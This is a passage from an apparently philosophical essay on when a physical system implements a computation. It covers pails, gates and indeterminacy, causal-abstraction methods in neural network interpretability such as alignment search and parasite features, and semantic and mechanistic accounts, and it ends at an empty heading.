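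Sprevak still considers the idea of independent components an important insight. But nobody has yet explained independence in a way that includes every real computer and excludes every rock, and he suspects the explanation must appeal to what the components represent.

### Pails with good equipment

Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that requiring the right inputs and outputs is not enough to rule out minds in pails of water, even though a pail has no eyes or hands. In *Online Papers*, he describes his target as arguments that functional descriptions either fit any complex system or only describe behaviour.

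The argument depends on the devices that connect a system to the world. We could fit Hinckfuss's pail with sensors that stir the water differently for every crate, so that the ripples record everything that has arrived. Another device would read the ripples and give the output that the load counter would have given. The water would then have the right inputs and outputs, and we could group its states so that they follow the counter's table. With much better equipment, we could do the same for the table of a human mind.

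Removing the equipment doesn't change the water. Functionalists usually say that the mind depends on what lies between the senses and the muscles, since people who lose their sight and can no longer move don't lose their minds. But then the bare pail seems to qualify too, because it differs from the equipped pail only in its inputs and outputs.

The equipment was surely doing all the computing, but a definition of implementation has to explain why that matters. Chalmers can answer that the water lacks separate parts that interact in the right way. How well this answer works depends on how strictly we read his conditionals.

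As the robot's memory cells age, a worn cell might hold a 1 at a lower voltage than a new cell does, and a new cell might not register such a weak signal from its neighbour. On a strict reading, every state that counts as 1 in one cell must work with every state that counts as 1 or 0 in the others, including worn states with new ones. The robot could fail this test and still always count its crates correctly, because its cells age together and a worn cell never has to work with a new one. We could relax the test to cover only states that occur at the same age. But a defender of the three notepads could then ask to relax it in the same way, since a notepad with three marks never normally sits beside one with two.

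Godfrey-Smith's proposal, as Shagrir reports it, also requires that components correspond to independent parts of the system and that the detailed states grouped together in each part be physically similar. The voltages that count as 1 in a new cell and a worn cell are close together, but the ripples that count as "2 kilograms left over" may have nothing in common except that the output device treats them alike.

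The condition compares states only within a single machine, so different machines can be made of very different materials, and Block's cats and mice needn't resemble his electrical switches. But it does mean that we can't tell what a machine computes without knowing something about its physical make-up, which many functionalists had hoped to ignore. Similarity is also a matter of degree. Sprevak notes that ordinary computers group together electrical signals in different components and places, and Chalmers doubted from the start that any objective line separates natural groups from unnatural ones.

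### Two minds in one machine

Shagrir accepts that very few systems implement the complex automata that might be minds, but he worries that a system that implements one of them could implement several at once.

Shagrir starts from a small electronic part that works as an AND gate if we group its voltages one way and as an OR gate if we group them another way. Other parts can be built to play other pairs of roles. He argues that we could build a machine of any size that implements two different automata, each with the same number of gates and the same amount of memory, by choosing and connecting the right parts. Whichever grouping we choose, we use it throughout the machine, and every strong conditional holds under both groupings. Godfrey-Smith's similarity condition doesn't rule out either grouping, because each group is a continuous range of voltages.

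Philosophers call this kind of case indeterminacy of computation. If implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, such a machine could have two minds. The two might run the same program in different states, so that one experiences a red ball and the other a blue one.

Chalmers doesn't find this alarming. The computer on his desk runs a text editor and a clock program at the same time, and a more powerful computer could run two artificial minds. He suggests ascribing a mind to a physical system together with an automaton it implements, so that one system can have more than one mind. But his two programs would normally use different parts of the memory or run at different moments, whereas Shagrir's two automata use all the same parts at all the same times. In a companion paper, *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012), Shagrir argues that this raises hard questions about knowledge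 and about how minds depend on brains. For example, the second mind would be deluded about the world and have no effect on it.

Shagrir calls it ad hoc to count only the most detailed automaton. The part in Shagrir's example distinguishes three ranges of voltage, so its most detailed description is neither AND nor OR. If we discovered that some of our neurons had three stable states, where we had thought they had two, we wouldn't conclude that we had never had minds.

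### How many automata are left?

Even if causal structure leaves several candidate computations, it may exclude nearly all the others. An automaton with four states and two possible inputs, such as the load counter, has a table with eight entries. Each entry can be any of the four states, so if we ignore outputs there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible tables.

Suppose a device has exactly four physical states and responds to the two kinds of crate in a fixed way. Rewiring it could make it follow any of the 65,536 tables, but without rewiring we can only choose which physical state to call 0, which to call 1, and so on. There are 24 ways to label the states, so the device implements at most 24 of the tables, or about one in 2,700. For eight states the proportion is at most one in about seven billion, and it keeps shrinking as the number of states grows.

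The counting argument is most persuasive for automata with about as many states as the device. A notepad has far more states than the load counter, so there are many more ways to group them, and counting alone doesn't rule those groupings out. The argument also won't satisfy anyone who thinks an account of implementation must leave exactly one computation for each system.

But scientists don't need a system to perform just one computation. If Shagrir is right, a chip may perform several, but whether it implements the load counter still has a definite answer. Most chips don't, and a chip with the wrong wiring fails however anyone describes it. Egan (2012) argues that computational explanation can work even if strange implementations remain possible in principle, provided that we consider what a computation is used for. Computational functionalists need more, because they want the causal facts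 alone to determine which minds exist.

### The part that never moves

Tim Maudlin raised a different problem in 1989. He questioned whether strong conditionals could matter to conscious experience at all.

The binary crate counter might use a wire to carry a signal to the fours digit when the total goes from three to four. If only two crates arrive one morning, the wire is never used. If someone had put a piece of rubber in the wire's connector before work, every digit would still have done the same thing that morning. But the device would no longer have implemented the counter, because a fourth crate would have taken it from three to zero.

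Chalmers reports Maudlin's view that a similar blockage in an idle part of a conscious machine could hardly change or remove the machine's experience, since everything that actually happens in the machine stays the same. Yet the blockage changes which computation the machine performs. Using an elaborate imaginary device, Maudlin concludes that the mind isn't based on computation.

Computational functionalists can't drop the strong conditionals, because Putnam's argument that a rock implements every finite automaton would then apply again. They can answer that blocking one idle part produces a slightly different automaton, and that both automata may be sufficient for the same experience. This is plausible for one wire, but harder to accept if we block every idle part, one after another, until the machine can only go through the states it was going to go through anyway.

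Another answer is that idle parts do matter, just as Chalmers's videotape lacks a mind because it couldn't have gone differently. Chalmers doesn't claim to have settled Maudlin's argument, which he says deserves a full treatment.

I find the second answer more convincing for understanding than for feeling. It is strange to think that a pain could depend on a wire that carries no signal, but not that following an argument could depend on what someone would do if things were different. Someone who understands why the medicine should come first would change their mind if the clinic released them from the promise, and this is true of them even if the clinic never does so.

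## Can one neural network implement every algorithm?

Claims about what the pail would have done are hard to test, because nobody can set its molecules one by one. Such tests are easy with artificial neural networks. A network is a program whose variables, called neurons, each hold a number. The neurons form layers, and each layer computes its numbers from the layer before it, using connection strengths called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are mostly right. During a run, researchers can read any neuron's value, replace it with another and see how the output changes.

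Even so, nobody knows in advance what method a network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out, which means deciding whether a given network implements a given algorithm. (The network is itself a program running on a chip, so they take one implementation for granted and look for another.)

### Causal models

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats implementation as a relation between two causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and, for each variable, a mechanism that computes its value from other variables.

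The example comes from research on reasoning in children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to judge whether the pairs are alike. The answer is yes if the pictures match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. Two diamonds followed by two smiling faces is a yes, and so is a diamond and a square followed by a smile and a frown. Two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown is a no. Chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not yet done so.

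One algorithm for the task uses three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs match and 0 if they differ, the reverse of the exclusive-or gate in Block's adder. If A₁ to A₄ are the four pictures, each coded as 0 or 1, the mechanisms are:

B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)

C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

An intervention replaces a mechanism. If we hold B₂ at 1, it stops depending on the second pair of pictures, and C depends only on the first pair. An interchange intervention gives a variable the value it would have had on another input. For example, we could show the circuit two diamonds but set B₁ to the value it takes for a diamond and a square.

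### A network that implements the circuit

Geiger and colleagues also describe a small network for the same task. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, and its first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first two pictures match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of h₁ and h₂ is 1 and the other is 0. So p = h₁ + h₂ is 0 for a matching first pair and 1 for a mixed one, and q = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output neuron adds the first two, subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two, and replaces any negative total with 0.

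| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Total | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

To show that this network implements the circuit, we assign h₁ and h₂ to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. B₁ counts as 1 when h₁ equals h₂, and B₂ counts as 1 when h₃ equals h₄. C counts as 1 when the output is 0. We ignore the second layer, which corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

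The mapping must also hold under interventions. Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1, so that only the first pair matches and the answer is no. We then set h₁ and h₂ to 1 and 0, the values they would have if the first two inputs were 1 and 0. This makes p equal to 1, and the output falls to 0, which means yes. In the circuit, the corresponding intervention sets B₁ to 0. B₂ is already 0, so C becomes 1, which also means yes.

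The general condition is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

L is the detailed, low-level model and H is the simpler, high-level one. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and use τ to translate the result into the circuit's terms. On the right, we use ω to translate the intervention and then run the circuit. The two results must match for every intervention i that has a translation.

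*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't determine where in the network each of the circuit's variables is. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the equation holds and each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. The small network meets this condition. Chalmers places a similar requirement on combinatorial state automata, whose components must occupy separate parts of the system.

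### Changing the coordinates

That network's weights were chosen by hand rather than learned. Training rarely produces such a tidy network, because it tends to spread each piece of information over many neurons that also carry other information.

Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 1, and the rest of the network responds to their sum in one way and to their difference in another. Neither neuron has a separate role. We can describe the pair with new coordinates, the sum (4) and the difference (2), which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees and rescaling them. To raise the sum to 6 without changing the difference, we set the neurons to 4 and 2.

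Geiger and colleagues call a reversible change of coordinates like this a translation. H is an abstraction under translation of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translated version of L. They propose that a system implements a computation if and only if the computation is an abstraction of the system under a translation from a suitable class. In earlier experiments on networks trained to judge pairs, they couldn't find the XNOR circuit in groups of neurons, but they found it after rotating the axes of a layer.

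Geiger and colleagues use another circuit to question which translations are suitable. It has a part D₁ that checks whether the first pair matches, and a part D₂ that computes the final answer directly from all four pictures. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on it. We can still translate this circuit into the original one by treating D₁ as B₁ and XNOR(D₁, D₂) as B₂, but simple interventions then become strange. To set B₁ to 1, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also rebuild D₂ so that it compares only the last two pictures. Many people would say that the new circuit doesn't perform the three-gate algorithm.

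### Sutter's theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if we allow every translation. They call the translation an alignment map. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction under translation of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and of digital images.
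2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some state would make the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly on every input.

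The theorem covers only interventions that use values some input could produce, as interchange interventions do. The fifth assumption also limits "any algorithm" to algorithms for the task that the network already solves, so a network that judges pairs of pictures doesn't implement a word processor like WordStar.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. By the second assumption, a layer's state identifies the input. There are far more real numbers than listable states, so we can choose new coordinates in which each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. One coordinate can then stand for B₁, because the input determines whether the first pair matches.

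Now we copy that coordinate from a run with a different input. The copied coordinate identifies the new input, while the others still identify the old one. This mixture usually doesn't occur in an ordinary run, so we can have the map treat it as any unused state. We work out what the algorithm would answer after the same intervention and choose a state that makes the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

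This closely resembles the notepad that "implemented" a prime tester. A layer that never loses information is an input memory, and whoever writes the mapping has to run the algorithm themselves. Chalmers would object that each new coordinate is spread over a whole layer instead of occupying its own region. But that objection would also rule out the rotated axes that revealed the XNOR circuit in trained networks.

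### What happened in the experiments

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it. Researchers look for one using a method called distributed alignment search. They run the network on two inputs, copy the chosen coordinates from one run into the other, and train the map to make the network's answers match the algorithm's under the same intervention. The score is the percentage of matches on new test cases.

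Sutter and colleagues first trained small networks, with three layers of 16 neurons, to judge pairs of items, and the networks were more than 99% accurate. They then tested three algorithms. One checks each pair and compares the results, as the XNOR circuit does. Another stores only whether the first pair matches, and the third stores only a copy of the first item. With rotated axes, the scores for the two algorithms that check pairs dropped sharply in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, which can bend and fold the space of neuron values as well as turn it, both scored close to 100% in every layer.

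The algorithm that copies the first item scored about 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing. Follow-up tests suggest that the nonlinear map was too small to learn what the theorem guarantees. It scored at most 55% on its own training examples when there were 1.28 million of them, but over 99% when there were only 1,000.

Geiger and colleagues write that multi-layered reversible networks, the kind used for the nonlinear maps, couldn't learn the required translations. This is true for the copying algorithm but not for the other two.

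Untrained networks, whose weights are random, also scored well. On the picture task, one reached over 80% with the most complex map. The next test used Pythia, a family of language models. Two people appear in a story, and the model must complete a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The algorithm stores whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size.

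These untrained models fail the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They also don't implement the algorithm under Geiger and colleagues' definition, which requires a network to match the algorithm without interventions too. If researchers translate the neurons into new coordinates and back without copying anything, the network is unchanged and still gets the names wrong. It scores perfectly only when they copy coordinates between runs, because the map can then compute the answer for the network. So a perfect score under interventions is poor evidence that a network uses an algorithm, at least when the map is this powerful.

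### Allowing only linear maps

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can turn, stretch or shear the space but cannot bend or fold it. A linear map is therefore much less able to do the task itself. In the Pythia experiments, scores with linear maps rose during training roughly when the model's own performance did, while the most complex nonlinear map scored nearly 100% throughout. A separate reason to prefer linear maps is that a later layer can easily use information that the neurons hold in linear form. Researchers still rely on them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, describes searching for an alignment with a matrix that only turns the axes.

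But some networks don't store information this way. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat sequences, which encode a symbol's position in the size of a signal and its identity in the direction. A rule that allows only linear maps would miss a real algorithm in such a network. (They knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable of this kind.)

Linear maps can also find algorithms that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) imagines adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It isn't connected to anything later in the network, so it can't affect the output. A different direction in the same layer controls the verb. Suppose a negative value along that direction gives "is", a positive one gives "are", and the value is −0.5 for both "the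 man" and "the woman".

We again change the coordinates to a sum and a difference:

| | Gender neuron | Verb value | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "The man", with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Copying the sum changes the verb from "is" to "are". The gender neuron does nothing, but this change makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They also prove a version for pure rotations under stricter assumptions.

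The gender example is easy to catch, because without interventions the model still writes "the woman is". A more worrying case involves the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A plausible algorithm adds the ones, adds the tens and uses a variable to record whether to carry a one. Rotations alone couldn't locate this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates apparently could. When researchers copied the carry value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, the model answered 81 instead of 91.

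Sutter and colleagues then removed those two dimensions from the layer. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% when they removed random pairs of dimensions. The direction that distinguished sums with a carry was also at right angles to the one that moved the answer by ten, whereas in a genuine case of verb agreement a single direction could both distinguish the inputs and change the answer. The same method could also move answers by amounts other than ten. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the removal test isn't conclusive, but it is strong evidence that Llama wasn't using this carry variable.

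### Penalising complicated maps

We could penalize maps for complexity instead of banning some of them. This fits part of the evidence from Pythia, where an eight-layer map matched the algorithm at every stage of training, but maps with only one or two layers matched it perfectly only later. We might say that the algorithm becomes easier to find as the network learns it.

It is hard to decide how much of a gain in accuracy should justify added complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's neurons. A powerful probe can learn the fact for itself. Researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's complexity against its accuracy but, as Sutter and colleagues point out, never settled on one.

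Simplicity also doesn't separate the translations we want to allow from those we want to rule out. The translation that turned the idle part D₁ into a working part of the XNOR circuit needed only one extra gate, and the gender parasite needed only a sum and a difference.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a more specific limit, defining a network's representations with linear maps that can't amplify a signal. This might block some parasites, since the proof for linear maps relies on stretching small differences until they change the output. But rotations can also have parasites, and they don't stretch anything. The paper also notes that the same two models can have more than one alignment between them.

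### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the liberal definition. They compare the theorem to proofs that capable agents must contain a model of the world, which also put no limit on how contrived the mapping may be. If a translation gives us reliable control over a network, they see no reason to deny that the network implements the algorithm. But they add that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in untested cases.

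Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes or two faces match, and we explain this by saying that she uses the XNOR algorithm. If she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to be able to match arrows too. If she can't match arrows, we were wrong about what she had learned.

Some contrived maps fail this kind of test, but the test has to use inputs of a different kind from those the map was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on entirely different names, it scored low. Their maps for untrained models did very well on new test cases that used familiar names.

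Predicting Llama's outputs isn't enough to show that it uses the carrying algorithm either, because any correct method of addition predicts its answer to nearly every new sum. To choose between methods, we need to test predictions that differ between them. If Llama used the carry variable that the map picked out, removing it should have caused errors in many of the sums that involve a carry.

If every translation is allowed, two networks that solve the same task and meet the theorem's other assumptions implement the same algorithms, as long as both are large enough to implement them. This leads computational functionalists back to behaviourism, and testing the networks on more new inputs doesn't avoid the problem.

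Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict how a system will change with further training, which can distinguish networks that currently behave alike. Suppose two delivery robots respond identically to every message about promises. One has a single internal variable for whether a promise is still in force, and the other has a separate rule for each item it carries. Engineers then use only messages about medicine to teach both robots that a clinic's written notice can release them from a promise. The first robot will probably apply the lesson to groceries too, but the second probably won't.

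## What besides causal structure could settle which computation a system performs?

Requiring a system to satisfy strong conditionals rules out the claim that rocks compute, but it doesn't settle whether Shagrir's electronic gate computes AND or OR. The gate distinguishes three voltage ranges. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise.

| | Second input low | Second input middle | Second input high |
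|---|---|---|---|
| First input low | low | middle | middle |
| First input middle | middle | middle | middle |
| First input high | middle | middle | high |

To get a gate for 0s and 1s, we have to group the middle range with either the low or the high range. The gate computes AND if low and middle both count as 0, and OR if middle and high both count as 1.

| Inputs | Output if only high counts as 1 (AND) | Output if only low counts as 0 (OR) |
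|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Measuring the gate more carefully wouldn't settle whether to join the middle range to "low" or to "high". Swapping those two words throughout the first table gives the same table, so nothing in the gate's causal structure is a reason to choose one over the other.

The problem is milder for a gate with only two voltage ranges. Suppose its output is high if at least one input is high. The gate computes OR if high counts as 1, and AND if low counts as 1, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir therefore separates the choice of which voltages to group together from the choice of which mathematical value to assign each group.

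Shagrir (2018), in *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, cites a proof by Fresco and colleagues that the two readings are extremely unlikely to be equivalent in a system with five or more such gates.

### What the voltages stand for

Shagrir would settle which computation a gate performs by considering what its voltages represent. He imagines a two-range gate in a robot arm, with one input from each side of the gripping surface. In one robot, a high input means something is pressing on that side, and a high output means something is pressing on at least one side. We would explain the arm's movements by saying that the gate computes OR. In another robot, a low input means pressure on that side, and a low output means pressure on both sides. The gate is physically the same, but we would explain this arm's movements by saying that the gate computes AND.

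This is the semantic view of computation. Shagrir thinks the gate implements both AND and OR whether or not it has content, and that content determines which of them counts as its computation.

Sprevak has also defended the view that computation essentially involves representation. Michael Rescorla takes the more moderate view that some computations require particular contents and others don't. He describes two identical machines that run a program for finding greatest common divisors, one in a society that writes numbers in base ten and the other in a society that uses base thirteen. Given "12" and "20", both machines print "4". This is correct in base ten, but in base thirteen the inputs mean fifteen and twenty-six, whose greatest common divisor is one. Only the first machine computes greatest common divisors, although the two have the same causal structure.

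The semantic view needs an account of where content comes from. We can appeal to the engineers to explain the delivery robot's content, but nobody designed the brain. If we hope to explain what brain states represent by what the brain computes, we can't also use what they represent to determine what it computes. Shagrir also accepts that some internal states have no content, and that in such cases there may be no answer to which computation the system performs.

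Egan objects in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the two arms are distinguished by causal facts, namely how pressure changes the voltage and how the voltage moves the arm. On her view, talk of representation only summarises these facts.

I doubt that either answer fully settles whether the gate computes AND or OR. If a high voltage means pressure, then a low voltage means no pressure. The first robot's gate gives a low output exactly when there is no pressure on the left and no pressure on the right, so we can still describe it as AND. To get OR, we have to decide that the signal represents pressure rather than its absence. That choice seems natural, but neither the wiring nor the list of what each voltage means requires it.

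### What the parts are for

In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini gives a mechanistic account of computation that relies on functions instead of content. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but only pumping is its function. Similarly, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain states according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the states are made of. A pail of water in the sun has no such function, so it doesn't compute.

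We decide whether the gate works as an AND gate or an OR gate by looking at the parts around it. Suppose its output goes to the motor that closes the delivery robot's gripper. If the motor runs whenever the voltage is above the low range, middle and high voltages have the same effect, so the gate works as an OR gate. If the motor runs only on a high voltage, the gate works as an AND gate.

But if the motor has three speeds, one for each range, the surrounding parts don't group the ranges either. Shagrir points out that we can extend the ambiguity in this way to the whole system. Some defenders of the mechanistic approach therefore appeal to facts about the environment, such as what the gripper has to hold. This may work, but then we couldn't work out what the robot computes from a complete description of its insides alone.

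Other critics of Shagrir say that we needn't choose between AND and OR, because the gate's real computation is the full three-range table, which describes everything the gate does. Shagrir replies that this would make it harder to say that different machines can perform the same computation. An engineer might replace this gate with an ordinary AND gate without changing how the robot works. We would like to say that both gates computed AND, but on this proposal they performed different computations.

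Piccinini ties functions to the goals of living things, so the robot's chip has the function of counting crates because counting helps the people who use it. On this view, a physically identical chip that formed by accident on an empty planet would have no function and so would compute nothing. Computational functionalists will find this hard to accept if the chip is complex enough to run a mind.

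### Who does the work?

Whoever wrote out the mapping for the notepad that "tested for primes" had to do the division. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson turned this objection into a test in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

Aaronson considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess, given some elaborate mapping from movements of water to moves on the board. Suppose we write a program that measures the waterfall and translates the result into good moves. If another program could play just as well without the waterfall, using about the same time and memory, then the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess. A real chess computer does contribute, because finding the moves without it takes much more work.

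This explains well what is wrong with the notepad and with the nonlinear maps used to find algorithms in untrained neural networks. It also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the waterfall, because how much work a problem needs is a mathematical question.

But the test is of little use for a single gate, because working out AND yourself takes about as much effort as reading a voltage and deciding whether to call it 1. Translating is clearly different from computing only for problems that can grow, such as chess on larger and larger boards. Even in a big circuit made of Shagrir's gates, the AND reading and the OR reading are equally easy to apply, so the circuit saves as much work under either. The test excludes mappings that do the computing themselves, but neither of these does, so it can't decide between them.

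Brian Tomasik, who writes about the possibility of suffering in digital systems, suggests that we needn't choose a single interpretation. We can count all of them but give much less weight to the contrived ones. One way to do this is to write each mapping m as briefly as possible in some fixed language and use its length in bits, L(m):

$$w(m) = 2^{-L(m)}$$

If the robot's ordinary mapping takes 20 bits to describe and a strange one takes 1,000, the ordinary one gets 2⁹⁸⁰ times as much weight. With this weighting, we don't have to draw a sharp line between real and fake implementations by deciding how much complexity is too much.

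The two readings of Shagrir's gate are equally simple, so each gets half the total weight if we consider no others. That may be right for a gate, but it is hard to know what it would mean for a mind. If a machine runs two minds under two equally simple mappings, presumably neither has half an experience. Tomasik can accept the split because he thinks that calling a process conscious is partly a decision about what to care about, but someone who believes there is a definite fact about who is in pain can't accept it.

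Encryption causes another difficulty, because computers can do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it first. The mapping for such a computation has to include the key, and a 256-bit key would divide the computation's weight by about 10⁷⁷. But encrypting the robot's load total doesn't make its adding any less real. The weights also depend on the language we use to write the mappings. This matters little for very long mappings, but it could reverse the result for one as short as "high counts as 1".

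### Someone to read the answer

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, argue that a system computes only if something uses it to compute. They start from physics, where scientists represent a physical object in a theory and use the theory to predict what the object will do. With a computer, we do the reverse and use a physical object whose behaviour we understand well to solve an abstract problem.

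To add 01 and 10, for example, we encode them as voltages, let the circuit run, and decode the final voltages as 11. This requires a well-tested theory of the circuit, a way of encoding and decoding, at least one basic operation, and a match between the circuit's behavior and the mathematics. Horsman and colleagues say that without encoding and decoding, there is only a physical system changing over time.

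They call whatever does the encoding and decoding a computational entity. If this is a student with a calculator, an observer can find out whether the student is using it. A cat that walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program for solving differential equations isn't solving them, because it can't do the necessary encoding. So whether a system computes depends on whether it has a user, which is a matter of fact.

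The user needn't be conscious or even alive, and could be another computer. People can also be part of a computation without being its users. For example, the human "computers" of earlier times each did a few small sums, often without knowing what the whole calculation was for.

On this account, the gate computes AND if its user decodes only high voltages as 1, and OR if its user decodes only low voltages as 0. With two users, it could compute both, which seems harmless.

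Horsman and colleagues accept that if the student dies before reading the display, the calculator hasn't computed anything, although it went through the same steps as it would have otherwise. They compare the calculator to Egyptian hieroglyphs, which in their view were only potentially communication during the centuries when nobody could read them. I find this more plausible for messages than for sums, because the natural explanation for the right answer on the display is that the calculator worked it out.

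For brains, we would also have to identify the user. We could say that one part of the brain decodes the output of another, as the gripper's motor "decodes" the gate's output. But then the account becomes very similar to Piccinini's, and the motor with three speeds is a problem for both.

### Searle on syntax

Searle would say that all of these proposals fail for the same reason. His claim about the wall and WordStar is famous, but in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he says that it isn't his main point, and that stricter rules about causes and conditionals might well exclude the wall. His main argument goes like this:

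1. Computation consists of manipulating symbols, such as 0s and 1s, according to rules.
2. Physics describes things like mass, charge and voltage. Being a 0 isn't a physical property of this kind, because something is a 0 only if someone treats it as one.
3. So nothing computes in virtue of its physics alone, but only relative to someone who treats its states as symbols.

It follows that we could never discover that the brain is a computer in the way we discovered that the heart is a pump. We could interpret the brain as a computer, but we could interpret a stomach as one too. *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes* (Schweizer, 2012) explains Searle's view that a stomach also has inputs, internal processing and outputs, which someone could read as a code.

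Schweizer agrees that interpretation depends on our purposes, and he doubts that strong conditionals can change this. If a pocket calculator accepts only numbers of up to six digits, and so can't add a million and a million, does it implement addition? No physical machine can do everything an ideal one could, so we have to decide how many of the possible inputs a machine must handle to count as implementing a function. Schweizer thinks we can decide this only by referring to our purposes.

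Schweizer also imagines a person who carries out a program by hand but tosses a coin at every step, and follows the rule only if the coin lands heads. It happens to land heads every time, and the person reaches the right answer. Schweizer says the person has performed the computation, although no reliable causal process led from each step to the next.

Schweizer seems right about the single run. But he distinguishes performing a computation once from implementing the whole program, and a theory of minds needs the whole program to be implemented. A robot that followed its rules only when a coin landed heads, for example, would soon drop a crate. The six-digit calculator is also a weaker example than it looks, because we can say that it implements addition for numbers of up to six digits.

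The second step of Searle's argument is true of the names "0" and "1", as Shagrir's gate shows, but much less clearly true of everything computer scientists describe. For example, a certain voltage on one wire will switch another wire on whether or not anyone treats that voltage as a symbol.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, develops a similar argument into a case against conscious AI. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind. He separates two things that happen when we build a digital machine:

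- Discretization is physical. A transistor settles at one of a few stable voltages, which keeps out noise.
- Alphabetization is an act of meaning. Someone assigns the stable voltages to a fixed set of symbols, such as 0 and 1.

A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but it makes no difference to the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. Lerchner argues that physics can never provide the set of symbols. He says this requires a "mapmaker", a living agent that has experiences, forms concepts from them, and then attaches those concepts to physical tokens.

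He illustrates this with a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret them, the voltages represent a melody, the same melody backwards, or a list of stock prices. The physical process is identical in every case, so he concludes that the computation can't be part of that process. In the same way, an analogue clock is only moving metal until someone reads its hands as showing three o'clock.

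Lerchner believes that computational functionalists have the order backwards. Certain physical processes give rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and only then can there be computation. A program therefore can't produce consciousness, since there had to be a conscious being before it could count as a program at all. Adding cameras and arms wouldn't help, because the robot's controller would still only manipulate numbers. Lerchner does allow that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of what it was physically like and never because of the program it ran. (Whether a machine would need consciousness to be a moral agent is a separate question.)

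Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, support this conclusion and trace its main ideas to Searle and others. They argue that Piccinini's approach doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose where the system ends, which of its states to distinguish, and how to interpret them, and the physical facts don't determine these choices.

Even if we accept all of this about symbols, Lerchner's conclusion needs further support. It isn't obvious that only a conscious being can encode and decode, since Horsman and colleagues assign those tasks to circuits. Functionalists can also say that consciousness comes from the causal organisation we use the symbols to describe, rather than from the symbols themselves, and that this organisation would exist even if nobody had described it.

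Lerchner objects that a logic gate switches because its voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts, so the meaning of a symbol never causes anything. But a neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold. If pain can still have effects in a brain, we need a reason why it can't in a chip. Lerchner's reason is that living bodies physically constitute experience. That may be true, but it is a claim about consciousness and doesn't follow from his account of computation.

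He also argues that if running a program made a chip conscious, the chip's material would have to be capable of consciousness whatever program it ran. But loading a different program changes the pattern of charge in the chip's memory, and therefore which events in the chip cause which others. Two chips made of the same silicon can differ in these physical respects as much as a working brain differs from a dead one.

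### Ma and Kanai's reply

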